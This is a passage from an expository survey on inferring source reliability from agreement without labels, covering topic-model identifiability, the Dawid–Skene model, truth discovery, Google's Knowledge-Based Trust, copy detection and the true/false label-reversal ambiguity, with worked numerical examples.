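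The smallest shape is the correct one if the types are linearly independent and the documents are "sufficiently scattered". For three types, this means that the region the documents span must contain the circle inscribed in the true triangle, and a further condition rules out other triangles of the same size. Suppose six documents each blend two of the three types in the ratio 3 to 1, with one document for every choice of main and minor contributor. These documents are sufficiently scattered even though none is pure. At a ratio of 2 to 1 they would not be, because an upside-down triangle of the same size would also enclose them.

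The requirement is weaker than having pure documents, but still demanding. With r types, each type must be completely absent from at least r − 1 documents, as Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. They also show that the basic condition does not protect against noise, since an arbitrarily small disturbance can move the best solution far from the truth. To fix this, they require documents that come closer to the corners.

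With only two types, the condition doesn't help, because it then requires a pure document from each type. If such documents exist for R and U, the method correctly gives U an error rate of 40 percent. If the least reliable document is only half U, the method gives 20 percent. If the real types were R and F, but no document were more than 40 percent false, it would return U and miss the purely false authors. Minimum volume gives an estimate of the unreliable type that is no worse than the worst document, while assuming anchor words gives one as bad as the data allow. Chen and colleagues defend minimum volume as the most parsimonious explanation. That is a reason to prefer it, but it isn't evidence of how reliable the authors are.

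A related condition applies to the words instead of the documents. In *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016) analyze how often pairs of words occur in the same document. They choose the solution that minimizes the determinant of the matrix of correlations between topics. Chen and colleagues observe that this favors the largest shape. In the example, replacing U with F reduces the determinant to 16 percent of its value, so the criterion selects the R/F reading. The two criteria therefore give opposite answers about the same authors, even though their conditions have similar names.

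Some models require pure documents. For example, *Dynamic Topic Modeling with a Higher-Order Hypergraphical Representation* (2026) assumes that every topic active in a given period has an "anchor document". For author types, an anchor document could be an unedited personal blog or a technical report that quotes nobody.

### Assuming how the shares vary

Another approach assumes a distribution for how the shares vary between documents. Latent Dirichlet Allocation, the best-known topic model, draws each document's shares from a Dirichlet distribution. That distribution's concentration parameter controls whether documents tend to be nearly pure or evenly mixed. With two equally common types and a concentration of 2, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

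Do, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dirichlet Moment Tensors and the Correspondence Between Admixture and Mixture of Product*, prove that if the concentration is known, the frequencies in blended documents can be converted exactly into those of single-author documents. For two statements x and y and concentration c, the conversion is

single-author frequency of (x, y) = (c + 1) · p(x, y) − c · p(x) · p(y),

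where p is the frequency in the blended documents. In the R/U example with uniform shares, a statement is false with probability 0.2, and two statements from the same document are both false with probability 0.0533. The formula gives 3 × 0.0533 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. This is correct for a population of single authors, half of whom make false statements 40 percent of the time. A similar formula for three statements gives 0.032. The two-type solution from the previous section then returns error rates of 0 and 40 percent, and the ambiguity between U and F is gone.

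Documents with several authors also need the same number of statements each as single-author documents. But if the analyst allows for more types than exist, the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of documents instead of the square root.

The estimated error rates depend on the assumed distribution. An analyst who assumes a concentration of 1 instead of 2 would get error rates of about 4 and 36 percent from the same three frequencies. Longer documents could reveal the mistake, but only if the analyst checks the fit. Huang and colleagues object that methods based on triples of words require uncorrelated topics, and they point out that politics and the economy are correlated. Author types may be correlated too, for instance if sites that quote vaccine skeptics also tend to quote sellers of supplements.

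Such assumptions can be easy to miss. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the model with uniformly distributed shares amounts to minimizing volume when documents are long. Cirkovic and Wang (2026), in *Efficient Topic Model Estimation under Heavy-Tailed Document Lengths*, save computation by estimating topics from only the most extreme word counts, which come from very long documents. Their model assumes that the shares have the same distribution in long and short documents, but on the web, a long forum thread probably mixes its authors differently from a short press release.

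### Anchors for reliable authors, and their imitation

An anchor for the reliable type has to be something that only reliable authors write. Proofs and replicable measurements are natural candidates because they are hard to produce without knowing the subject. Suppose 10 percent of R's statements are proofs and U never gives one.

| | R | U | Document with 25% U | Document with 75% U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
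| Proofs | 10% | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Other truths | 90% | 60% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Falsehoods | 0% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

Both types now have an anchor. Let g be the percentage of proofs among R's statements and h the percentage of falsehoods among U's. The share of R in a document is its percentage of proofs divided by g, and the share of U is its percentage of falsehoods divided by h. The two shares must add up to one in each document:

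7.5/g + 10/h = 1,  2.5/g + 30/h = 1.

The solution is g = 10 and h = 40, which is correct even though neither document is pure.

Unreliable authors can easily copy proofs that they would struggle to find themselves. Suppose they reprint proofs from textbooks, so that proofs make up 5 percent of their statements and other truths 55 percent. The two documents then contain 8.75 and 6.25 percent proofs, and the equations give h = 80. The estimated share of the unreliable type falls by half, to 12.5 and 37.5 percent, because the method assigns the copied proofs and many other truths to R. This overstates the reliability of the documents and understates that of the unreliable type. Once proofs reach 6 percent of U's statements, U's true statements have the same mix as R's, and the method returns F again.

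If the analysis counts any passage that looks like a proof, an invalid imitation weakens the anchor as much as a copied proof does. Someone would have to check the proofs to exclude invalid ones, and a checked statement is a different kind of anchor because its truth value comes from outside the text. Dates might help distinguish an original from its later copies, but a topic model does not use them.

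Proofs also identify a narrower trait than reliability. They would distinguish mathematicians from other people but do little to help identify who is right about medicine or history. A careful journalist may never write anything that a careless one could not also write, in which case there is no anchor for careful journalists.

The anchors of the unreliable type can also fail, because reliable authors quote falsehoods to correct them. A fact-checking site that repeats a false claim at the top of every article would appear to draw heavily on the unreliable type. This accurately describes where the sentences came from, but it would make a reliable site look unreliable unless the analysis separates what a document asserts from what it only quotes.

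## Estimating source accuracy from agreement, and what copying does to it

The methods described so far sort authors into hidden types but don't determine which type is right. When several sources (single authors, websites or whole author types) answer the same questions, a model can instead treat the true answers as the hidden variable. Accurate sources agree with each other more often than careless ones do, so the pattern of agreement is evidence of how accurate each source is.

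### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model comes from medicine, where many entries in patient records contain errors. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating individual observers' error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

Let each question have K possible answers, and let πₖ be the share of questions whose true answer is k. When the truth is k, source j gives the answer x with probability θⱼ(x | k). The table of these probabilities is the source's confusion matrix. If the sources make their errors independently, the probability that m sources give the answers x₁, …, xₘ to a randomly chosen question is

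P(x₁, …, xₘ) = Σₖ πₖ · θ₁(x₁ | k) · θ₂(x₂ | k) · … · θₘ(xₘ | k).

This is the latent class formula, except that each observation is now a question with a hidden true answer instead of an author with a hidden type. The sources' answers are independent given the true answer. Kruskal's theorem still applies, so three sources can be enough to determine all the error rates, up to renaming the answers.

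Conditional independence here means that sources have no reason to share errors other than the question itself. It fails if they copy from each other, read the same newspaper or believe the same false theory.

As with author types, the hidden variable may also be something other than accuracy, such as party loyalty. The accuracy estimates would then measure loyalty instead.

### Accuracy from pairwise agreement

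For yes/no questions, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and assume that half the true answers are "yes". Let source i be right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is true, and define

qᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1.

A source that is always right has q = 1, one that guesses has q = 0, and one that is always wrong has q = −1. If t is the true answer and xᵢ is source i's answer, the product xᵢt is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is qᵢ.

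An observer cannot compute xᵢt without knowing t, but can compute the product of two sources' answers. Because t² = 1, we have x₁x₂ = (x₁t)(x₂t). The two factors are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

c₁₂ = q₁q₂.

With balanced questions, c₁₂ is the correlation between the two sources. It equals the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three sources give three such equations, and combining them eliminates q₂ and q₃:

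q₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose the observed correlations are c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, which correspond to agreement on 74, 66 and 62 percent of questions. Then q₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so q₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. If q₁ is 0.8, the other equations give q₂ = 0.6 and q₃ = 0.4, so the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If q₁ is −0.8, the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and every true answer is flipped as well. Choosing between this reversed solution and the first one requires an assumption from outside these data.

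Two sources would not be enough. A correlation of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 0.98 and 0.75.

The estimate is much more precise when the sources are more accurate. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the first source's accuracy in this example is about 2.5 percentage points. If three sources were each right 55 percent of the time, reaching the same precision would take roughly 30,000 questions, because their correlations would be only 0.01 and easily hidden by sampling noise.

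Real questions are rarely balanced. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, derive the general formula. Let b be the share of questions whose true answer is "yes" minus the share whose true answer is "no". Compute q from a source's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of question. The covariance between two sources is then

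qᵢqⱼ(1 − b²).

The new factor is the same for every pair, so it does not change the ranking of the sources, but it does change their estimated accuracies. If 90 percent of the true answers are "yes", then b = 0.8 and every covariance is 36 percent of what it would be if "yes" and "no" were equally common. An observer who overlooked this would estimate accuracies of 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62 instead of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

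If each source is equally accurate on both kinds of question, we can find b from the frequency of "yes" answers. If the two accuracies can differ, m sources have 2m + 1 unknowns, but their average answers and pairwise covariances give only 2m independent numbers, so we are one short however many sources we add. The missing number can come from how often three sources agree with each other, for the same reason that we needed three answers per author to separate two types.

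### From accuracies to answers

Once the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule gives the most probable answer to each question. This is a weighted vote in which a source with accuracy p has weight log(p / (1 − p)). If the source with accuracy 0.9 says "yes" and the sources with accuracies 0.8 and 0.7 say "no", the likelihoods are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for "no", so the two less accurate sources narrowly outvote the most accurate one.

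Dawid and Skene estimated accuracies and answers together with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts with a guess at the answers, often the majority vote, and scores each source against that guess. It then recomputes the answers, weighting each source by its score, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Parisi and colleagues point out that this procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", often stops at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. They suggest starting from an estimate based on the covariances instead of the majority vote.

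*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) proves how well such a procedure can work for yes/no questions. When sources differ widely in accuracy, the error rate of the estimated answers falls exponentially with the sum of the sources' q². By this measure, one source with an accuracy of 0.9 counts as much as 64 sources with an accuracy of 0.55. A source with an accuracy of 0.1 counts as much as one with an accuracy of 0.9, because an observer who knows its accuracy can reverse its answers.

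In one of their examples, a few sources are always right and all the others guess. If 100 of 10,000 sources are experts, a majority vote is wrong on about 16 percent of questions, because the experts' lead is no larger than the random variation among the guessers. With fewer experts, the majority vote approaches a coin toss. The Dawid–Skene method can find the experts from their agreement with each other and then nearly always gets the answer right. The guarantee holds only when the number of questions exceeds the square of the number of sources, so each of the 10,000 sources would have to answer more than 100 million questions.

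The advantage can disappear if a source's accuracy depends on the subject. Gao and Zhou analyze a case with two kinds of question and two equal groups of sources. Each group is right 80 percent of the time on its own subject and guesses on the other. Suppose 1,000 of a million questions are about history and the rest are about medicine. The model allows one accuracy per source, so it assigns about 0.8 to the medical experts and about 0.5 to the historians. It then follows the medical experts on history too, where they are guessing. Gao and Zhou's theorem, which holds for large samples, implies that the method gets at least 125 answers wrong with probability at least 0.3, however many sources there are.

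A majority vote does better here. The average source is right 65 percent of the time on either subject, so the majority's error rate falls exponentially as sources are added. The Dawid–Skene method's overall error rate is tiny in this example, but its errors are concentrated in the rarer subject, where it gave little weight to the sources who know that subject. Estimating a separate accuracy for each subject would solve the problem if the subjects were known. Gao and Zhou leave open whether a method that must infer both the subjects and the experts can have similar guarantees.

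### Questions with many possible answers

When questions have more than two possible answers, each source has a matrix of error rates. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, summarize how the identifiability results developed. Researchers first settled special cases such as yes/no questions. They then used the joint answers of three sources, which have a unique decomposition for the reasons Kruskal gave. These joint answers are hard to estimate, especially when most sources answer only a few questions.

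Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, show that pairs are enough if there are specialists. For two sources with confusion matrices A₁ and A₂, the table of joint answers is

R₁₂ = A₁ D A₂ᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the shares πₖ and the superscript T means transposing. A matrix usually has many factorizations of this kind. But suppose that for each possible answer, some source almost never gives that answer wrongly. In diagnosis, one doctor might say "measles" only when the patient has measles, and another might do the same for scarlet fever. These doctors may miss some cases, as long as they raise no false alarms. When the measles specialist says "measles", the answers of any other doctor then show how that doctor responds to real measles.

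A specialist's answer therefore plays the same role as an anchor word in a topic model. Ibrahim and colleagues use an existing algorithm for nonnegative matrix factorization under separability, the general form of the anchor-word assumption. Nobody needs to know in advance who the specialists are. One very accurate source can serve as the specialist for every answer, provided it has answered some of the same questions as the sources whose error rates we want to estimate. Not every source has to answer every question. Estimating three-way frequencies to a given precision requires at least about K times as many joint answers as estimating pairwise ones.

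Ibrahim and colleagues also have a version that works with weaker specialists, but it requires two separate groups of sources, each with specialists for every answer. Ibrahim and Fu require only one such group. Their method arranges all the pairwise tables in one large symmetric matrix and fills in the missing ones, including those that would pair each source with itself. These self-paired tables can't be estimated directly from data, because they describe a source answering the same question twice with independent errors.

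All these results hold only up to label swapping, and the pairwise ones also depend on the specialists existing. A contested subject may have no source whose "yes" is almost never wrong, and pairwise data may then fit many sets of error rates.

### Truth discovery

Computer scientists who combine conflicting databases and websites call the problem truth discovery. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) write in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* that its methods share one principle: a source is reliable if it often provides true information, and information is probably true if reliable sources provide it. Most methods alternate between estimating how reliable each source is and estimating which information is true, as the EM algorithm does.

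*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates the approach with five sources that list where five database researchers work. Only the first source is right about all five researchers.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
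| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Univ. of Washington | Univ. of Washington | Univ. of Washington |

With only the first three sources, a majority vote is correct for everyone except Carey, for whom the three sources give different answers. On the other four researchers, Source 1 always agrees with the majority, Source 2 does so three times and Source 3 twice. A method that weights sources by their accuracy therefore chooses Source 1's answer for Carey, UC Irvine, which is correct. If the accuracies are 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 and there are five possible wrong answers, the probability that UC Irvine is correct is about 90 percent.

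When a question has n possible wrong answers, the vote of a source with accuracy p has weight log(np / (1 − p)) instead of log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is positive whenever the source gives the true answer more often than any particular false one. With 100 equally likely false answers, an accuracy above 1 percent is enough, because sources that err independently will rarely make the same error. Agreement on a question with many possible answers is therefore stronger evidence of truth than agreement on a yes/no question, but only if the errors are scattered.

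Agreement alone cannot settle every case. A survey by Li and colleagues illustrates truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and Source 2 says Hawaii. The survey reports that truth discovery picks Hawaii because Source 2 is more reliable. But Sources 2 and 3 have symmetrical records. They agree with each other three times, and each agrees with Source 1 once, Source 2 on George Washington and Source 3 on Obama. Any method that uses only agreement must treat these two cases alike, so it cannot follow the majority on Washington and the minority on Obama, as the survey's example does. That would require outside information about the sources.

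Most truth discovery methods start by weighting every source equally, and Li and colleagues warn that the result may then depend on the majority. In one task they mention, 62 percent of the correct responses came from only one or two of 18 systems. Some researchers therefore start from a set of known answers or a trusted external source.

Sources with the same accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) compares two hypothetical lists of actors in a Harry Potter film. One names only Daniel Radcliffe and omits two other cast members, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. The other names Radcliffe and Watson, omits Grint and wrongly adds Johnny Depp. Each list is right about two of the four actors, but only the second includes a false name. The paper's model therefore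 estimates two error rates for each source, one for omitting truths and one for asserting falsehoods. This distinction matters for ordinary text because authors leave out most of what they know, and they rarely mean an omission as a denial.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Google researchers made the best-known attempt to apply these ideas to the whole web. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) proposed judging websites by the correctness of their facts instead of by the links that point to them. They used 2.8 billion facts that 16 automatic extraction systems had collected from more than two billion pages. Each fact has a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

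Extraction systems introduce many more errors than the pages contain. In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two do not mention it. Five extraction systems of varying quality read the pages and return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. A method that treats each combination of page and system as a separate source counts the two answers as tied, and may rate an accurate page as unreliable because a system misread it.

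The Google model avoids this with two layers. The first estimates what each page actually states, based on how reliable the extraction systems are. The second estimates which value is true, based on what the pages state and how accurate they are. In the example, the first layer estimates that the pages support "USA" by four to two. If each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false values, the probability that Obama is American is then 99.5 percent.

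By default, the model starts with an accuracy of 0.8 for every source. The researchers also tried basing each source's starting accuracy on the share of its extracted facts that appeared in Freebase, a public database. The table below compares the average squared error of the model's probabilities. In all four cases, the methods assigned probabilities to about 95 percent of the facts.

| | Default starting values | Starting values from Freebase |
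|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Two layers, with small sources merged | 0.090 | 0.059 |

The second layer and the merging reduced the error by about 30 percent when starting from default values, but by only 6 percent when starting from Freebase values. Starting the simpler model from Freebase values halved its error, so outside knowledge contributed more than the better model did. However, the researchers also used Freebase to decide which facts were true when they measured the error, so some of the gain from Freebase may come from using the same information twice.

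The project scored the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites from which, by the model's estimate, it had correctly extracted at least five facts. Those websites were about a fifth of the 26 million in the data. To check the scores, the researchers examined ten facts from each of 100 random websites that scored above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off topic or because the extraction was faulty, and none failed because its facts were false. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a high PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links.

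This is good evidence that high-scoring sites state correct facts, but the researchers did not report the same check for randomly chosen low-scoring sites, so it is hard to say how much more accurate the high-scoring sites are than average. The researchers did look at 15 popular gossip websites, all of which scored in the lower half.

The scores also cover a narrow kind of claim. A site's record on birthplaces and nationalities may be a poor guide to its reliability on the causes of a disease or the effects of a tax. Some of the facts were trivial, for instance that the films on a Hindi movie site are in Hindi. The model also treated websites as independent, although the researchers knew that some sites take their data from others.

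### What copying does to the agreement formula

Return to the three sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and add a fourth that reprints every answer of the third. Sources 3 and 4 have a correlation of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.32 with Source 1. An observer who applies the formula to Sources 1, 3 and 4 gets

q₃² = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1,  q₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.1024.

The formula gives estimated accuracies of 100 percent for Source 3 and 66 percent for Source 1, but their true accuracies are 70 and 90 percent. It has measured how closely each source follows Source 3, because Source 3's answers now best explain the agreement. Partial copying also reverses the ranking. If Source 4 copies 80 percent of its answers from Source 3 and produces the rest independently with the same accuracy as Source 3, the estimates are about 96 percent for Source 3 and 68 percent for Source 1.

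Asking more questions would not correct this error, but adding sources can reveal that something is wrong. If all four sources were independent, c₁₂ · c₃₄ would equal c₁₃ · c₂₄, since both are the product of all four q values. Here the first product is 0.48 and the second is 0.077.

The test does not show which sources depend on each other. Source 4 may copy Source 3, or Sources 3 and 4 may always be right while Sources 1 and 2 share many of their errors. Both explanations fit the data equally well, because taking Source 3's answers to be the truth does not change any source's answers.

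Parisi and colleagues study a more general version, in which a "cartel" of sources tries to reproduce a set of answers other than the truth. If the sources are independent, the covariances between different sources match the entries of a rank-one matrix, so a single list of numbers generates them all. One cartel raises the rank to two, and they conjecture that k independent cartels raise it to k + 1. Their method of weighting sources is robust if the cartel is small enough. The members don't have to conspire, because any group that shares a coherent error, such as a false medical theory, has the same effect. If such a group were larger than the group of accurate sources, the method could output the group's theory as the truth.

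### Shared errors as evidence of copying

An observer can learn more from agreement between sources when a question has many possible answers. Accurate sources will often agree without any contact because only one answer is true, but independent sources will rarely make the same mistake if many mistakes are possible. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this to how teachers catch students who copy in a multiple-choice quiz.

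Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turn the idea into a calculation. Let both sources have accuracy A, let each question have n equally likely false answers, and let a copier copy each answer with probability c. If the sources are independent, they give the same false answer with probability

(1 − A)² / n.

If one copies the other, the probability is

c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)² / n.

The first term covers copied answers, which are false whenever the original is false. For shared true answers, the corresponding probabilities are A² and cA + (1 − c)A². The results below assume an error rate of 20 percent, 100 possible false answers and a copying rate of 0.8.

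| Answers to one question | If independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

A shared falsehood is therefore far stronger evidence of copying than a shared truth. If two sources agree on nine questions out of ten and all nine shared answers are true, the ratios multiply to 1.2⁹ × 0.2, which is about 1, so the evidence is neutral. If two of the nine are false, the product is 1.2⁷ × 400² × 0.2, or about 115,000 to one in favor of copying.

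To tell which source copied, the method compares each source's accuracy on the shared answers with its accuracy on the rest. If a site is accurate about local history but often wrong on the answers it shares with a larger site, it probably copied those answers from the larger site.

The calculation requires knowing which shared answers are false, but finding that out is the goal of truth discovery. The algorithm therefore estimates copying, true answers and accuracies in turn and repeats the cycle. A source that copies 80 percent of its answers gets only a fifth of a vote when it repeats the original. The algorithm has to account for copying from the first round. Otherwise a much-copied source can win the early votes, and the errors it shares with its copiers are then mistaken for true answers. Even so, the algorithm may never converge, because changing the estimated truth can reverse the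 estimated direction of copying. The researchers stop it when it starts to alternate between answers.

They tested the method on lists of book authors from AbeBooks, a website where many bookstores sell books. The data contained 24,364 listings of 1,263 books from 877 stores. They checked the results for 100 random books against the book covers.

| Method | Books with the correct author list |
|---|---|
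| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting stores by accuracy | 79% |
| Detecting copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and treating similar lists as partial support | 89% |

Copy detection helped more than accuracy weights did, although the difference, 83 percent versus 79, is small for a sample of 100 books. A majority vote among the ten stores with the most copiers was right for only 58 percent of books, so the number of copiers a store had was a poor guide to its quality.

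The method also overestimated the stores' accuracy. For 46 stores with enough checked books, the average estimate was 61 percent and the measured average was 54 percent. The method can rank answers well even when its accuracy estimates are somewhat wrong, but those estimates would mislead someone who wanted to know how far to trust a particular store.

### When copy detection fails

The ratio of 400 depends on errors being spread evenly over 100 possibilities, but many real errors are common misconceptions. If half of all wrong answers to a question are the same misconception, two independent sources with a 20 percent error rate will share it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Under copying, the probability is about 0.08, so the ratio is only about 8. An analyst who assumes 100 equally likely errors will treat two shared misconceptions as evidence of 160,000 to one when they are worth about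 67 to one. The method would then wrongly classify independent sources as copiers. This does little harm for the misconception itself, because correlated errors should get less weight, but the sources also lose weight on questions that they answered independently and correctly.

Estimating each error's frequency from the data does not fully solve the problem. A false claim that one site invented and a thousand others reprinted is also common, so it would look like a misconception that many people hold independently.

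Yes/no questions are difficult for a similar reason. They have only one possible false answer, so the ratio for a shared falsehood is 4.2, and disagreements soon cancel it. Most general claims in ordinary text, such as whether a treatment works, are closer to yes/no questions than to lists of authors.

Copying from an accurate source is hard to detect because it produces few shared errors. If two sources are both right 99 percent of the time, each true claim they share raises the odds of copying by less than 1 percent, and 100 such claims only slightly more than double the odds. The copies add few falsehoods, but they multiply the votes for the source's few errors, and an observer who treats those votes as independent will be far too confident that the errors are true.

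Indirect copying is another difficulty. Two newspapers may take a story from the same agency, or a blog may copy a newspaper that copied the agency. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava consider only direct copying between pairs. Their test may detect that the two newspapers are related, but it has to treat one as the other's source, and it cannot identify the agency if the agency's own reports are missing from the data. Li and colleagues describe later methods that analyze all sources together to separate direct from indirect copying.

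Berti-Equille and colleagues list further complications. A site may copy national news but write its own local news, so its overall similarity to the original is low. Slow updates can make a copier seem independent, or an independent source seem like a copier. A source can also depend on another by disagreeing with it, as when a movie reviewer always contradicts a particular colleague. When questions have no true answer, such as ratings of the *Star Wars* films, similar answers may only reflect similar tastes.

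The method compares sources in pairs. The 877 bookstores form about 385,000 pairs, which took around three minutes to process. The 5.6 million websites in the Google project would form about 16 trillion pairs. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues described copy detection for billions of web sources as an open problem and left it out of their model, so a claim reprinted by a thousand sites counted as a thousand votes.

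## Deciding which type is truthful without labels

Copying distorts the evidence from agreement, but there is a more basic problem. Even if every source is independent and answers unlimited yes/no questions, the agreement formula still has two solutions, which give opposite answers to every question and rank the sources in opposite orders.

### The reversed solution

Let source i be right with probability pᵢ, and let tⱼ be the true answer to question j. If the sources err independently, the probability of a complete set of answers is a product with one factor for each answer. The factor for source i's answer to question j is pᵢ if that answer equals tⱼ, and 1 − pᵢ otherwise.

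Now replace every true answer with its opposite and every accuracy pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ. An answer that used to be right is now wrong, so its factor is 1 − (1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ, the same as before. An answer that used to be wrong is now right, and its factor is still 1 − pᵢ. No factor has changed, so both descriptions give every possible set of answers the same probability. (If the model also includes the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", that share π becomes 1 − π.)

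For example, suppose the true answer is "yes" and three sources have accuracies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They answer "yes", "yes" and "no" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. If the true answer is "no" and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the same answers also have probability 0.216, because the first two sources are wrong with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and the third is right with probability 0.3.

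The argument does not assume independence. In any model where the truth appears only as a hidden variable, swapping "true" and "false" gives the same data, so modeling copying or question difficulty in more detail would not help. Someone who starts with no preference between the two solutions should still consider them equally likely after reading the whole web. Sorting authors into types does not help either, because swapping the labels keeps every author in the same type but makes the most reliable type the least reliable.

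There are only two solutions if each source has a single accuracy for all questions, because the answers can then only flip together. If the accuracies on different subjects are unrelated, each subject's answers can flip separately, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 solutions for ten subjects.

### Better than chance

Researchers who use the Dawid–Skene model typically exclude the reversed solution by assumption. Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list the usual assumptions: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are on average, or one particular source is.

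The most demanding form requires this of every source. It excludes habitual liars and also sincere authors whose false theory makes them wrong about most questions on a subject. The data can contradict it. If half the true answers are "yes" and two independent sources disagree on more than half the questions, one of them must be right less than half the time. When a source's accuracy depends on the true answer, Shah and Zhou's version requires it to be at least 50 percent both when the answer is "yes" and when it is "no". A source that is right 95 percent of the time when the answer is "yes" and 40 percent of the time when it is "no" would fail, even though its answers are informative.

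*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption when combining the answers of several language models, and suggests excluding any model that does worse than chance. But for yes/no questions, an observer without labels cannot tell which models do worse than chance.

The average form of the assumption can hold despite bad sources if enough good ones outweigh them. Suppose four sources have an accuracy of 0.9 and six have an accuracy of 0.2. The average is 0.48, so applying the assumption selects the reversed solution, which gives the six bad sources an accuracy of 0.8. Adding one more source with an accuracy of 0.9 would raise the average to 0.52 and reverse every answer. The conclusion depends on how many good and bad sources there are, and on the web anyone can change those numbers by opening new accounts.

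Knowing that one particular source is right more often than wrong removes the need to assume that most sources are truthful. That source can be only slightly better than chance, since the others can supply the precision. If its accuracy is 0.55 and the other sources determine the answers almost perfectly, except for whether all of them are reversed, it will agree with the correct solution on 55 percent of questions and with the reversed one on 45 percent. With about 400 questions, 55 percent is two standard errors above an even split. However, someone has to know from outside the data that this source is better than chance.

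In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) argue that sources are generally better than chance, because people would not bother to communicate unless they were at least somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. This is plausible for communication as a whole, but most of what people say is routine. An author who is right on 95 percent of everyday matters and 30 percent of contested ones, and who writes about contested matters 5 percent of the time, is right about 92 percent of the time overall. So the argument could be correct even if most authors were wrong about most contested claims, which are the ones where a reader needs help.

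### One truth, many errors

Questions with many possible answers help, because the truth can be the most common answer even if most sources are wrong. Suppose each source gives the true answer with probability 0.3 and each of ten wrong answers with probability 0.07. The sources are wrong 70 percent of the time, but the truth is still more than four times as common as any single error.

This also rules out the reversed solution. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so sources that are usually wrong tend to agree with each other and can look truthful. When errors scatter evenly over several answers, no relabeling makes a wrong answer the one that sources repeat most. The assumption that errors scatter therefore replaces the assumption, needed for yes/no questions, that sources do better than chance.

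*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* gives a bound on how quickly a vote settles. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) is about repeated answers from one language model, but the mathematics is the same for N independent sources. If the true answer has probability p₁ and the wrong answers have smaller probabilities p₂, p₃ and so on, the most common answer is wrong with probability at most

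Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

In the example, this bound is about 0.3 percent for 100 sources. Now suppose that one misconception has probability 0.4 and the other nine errors share the remaining 0.3. By a matching bound, the chance that a vote of 1,000 sources picks the truth is less than 0.1 percent. A larger crowd makes the result more certain in both cases, so we can't tell from the certainty which case applies.

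If sources have an accuracy of 0.3, a shared misconception becomes more common than the correct answer once it accounts for more than 43 percent of all errors. A method that weights sources by their record on other questions can still find the correct answer in some of these cases, provided that the people who hold the misconception do worse on those other questions. It fails if otherwise careful sources share the misconception.

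Ai and colleagues shuffle the answer labels on every question, so that the correct option is A, B or C equally often. This spreads each model's errors evenly over the labels, but two models with the same misconception still choose the same wrong option on the same question, whatever its letter. The paper's main results exclude such cases by assuming that the models err independently.

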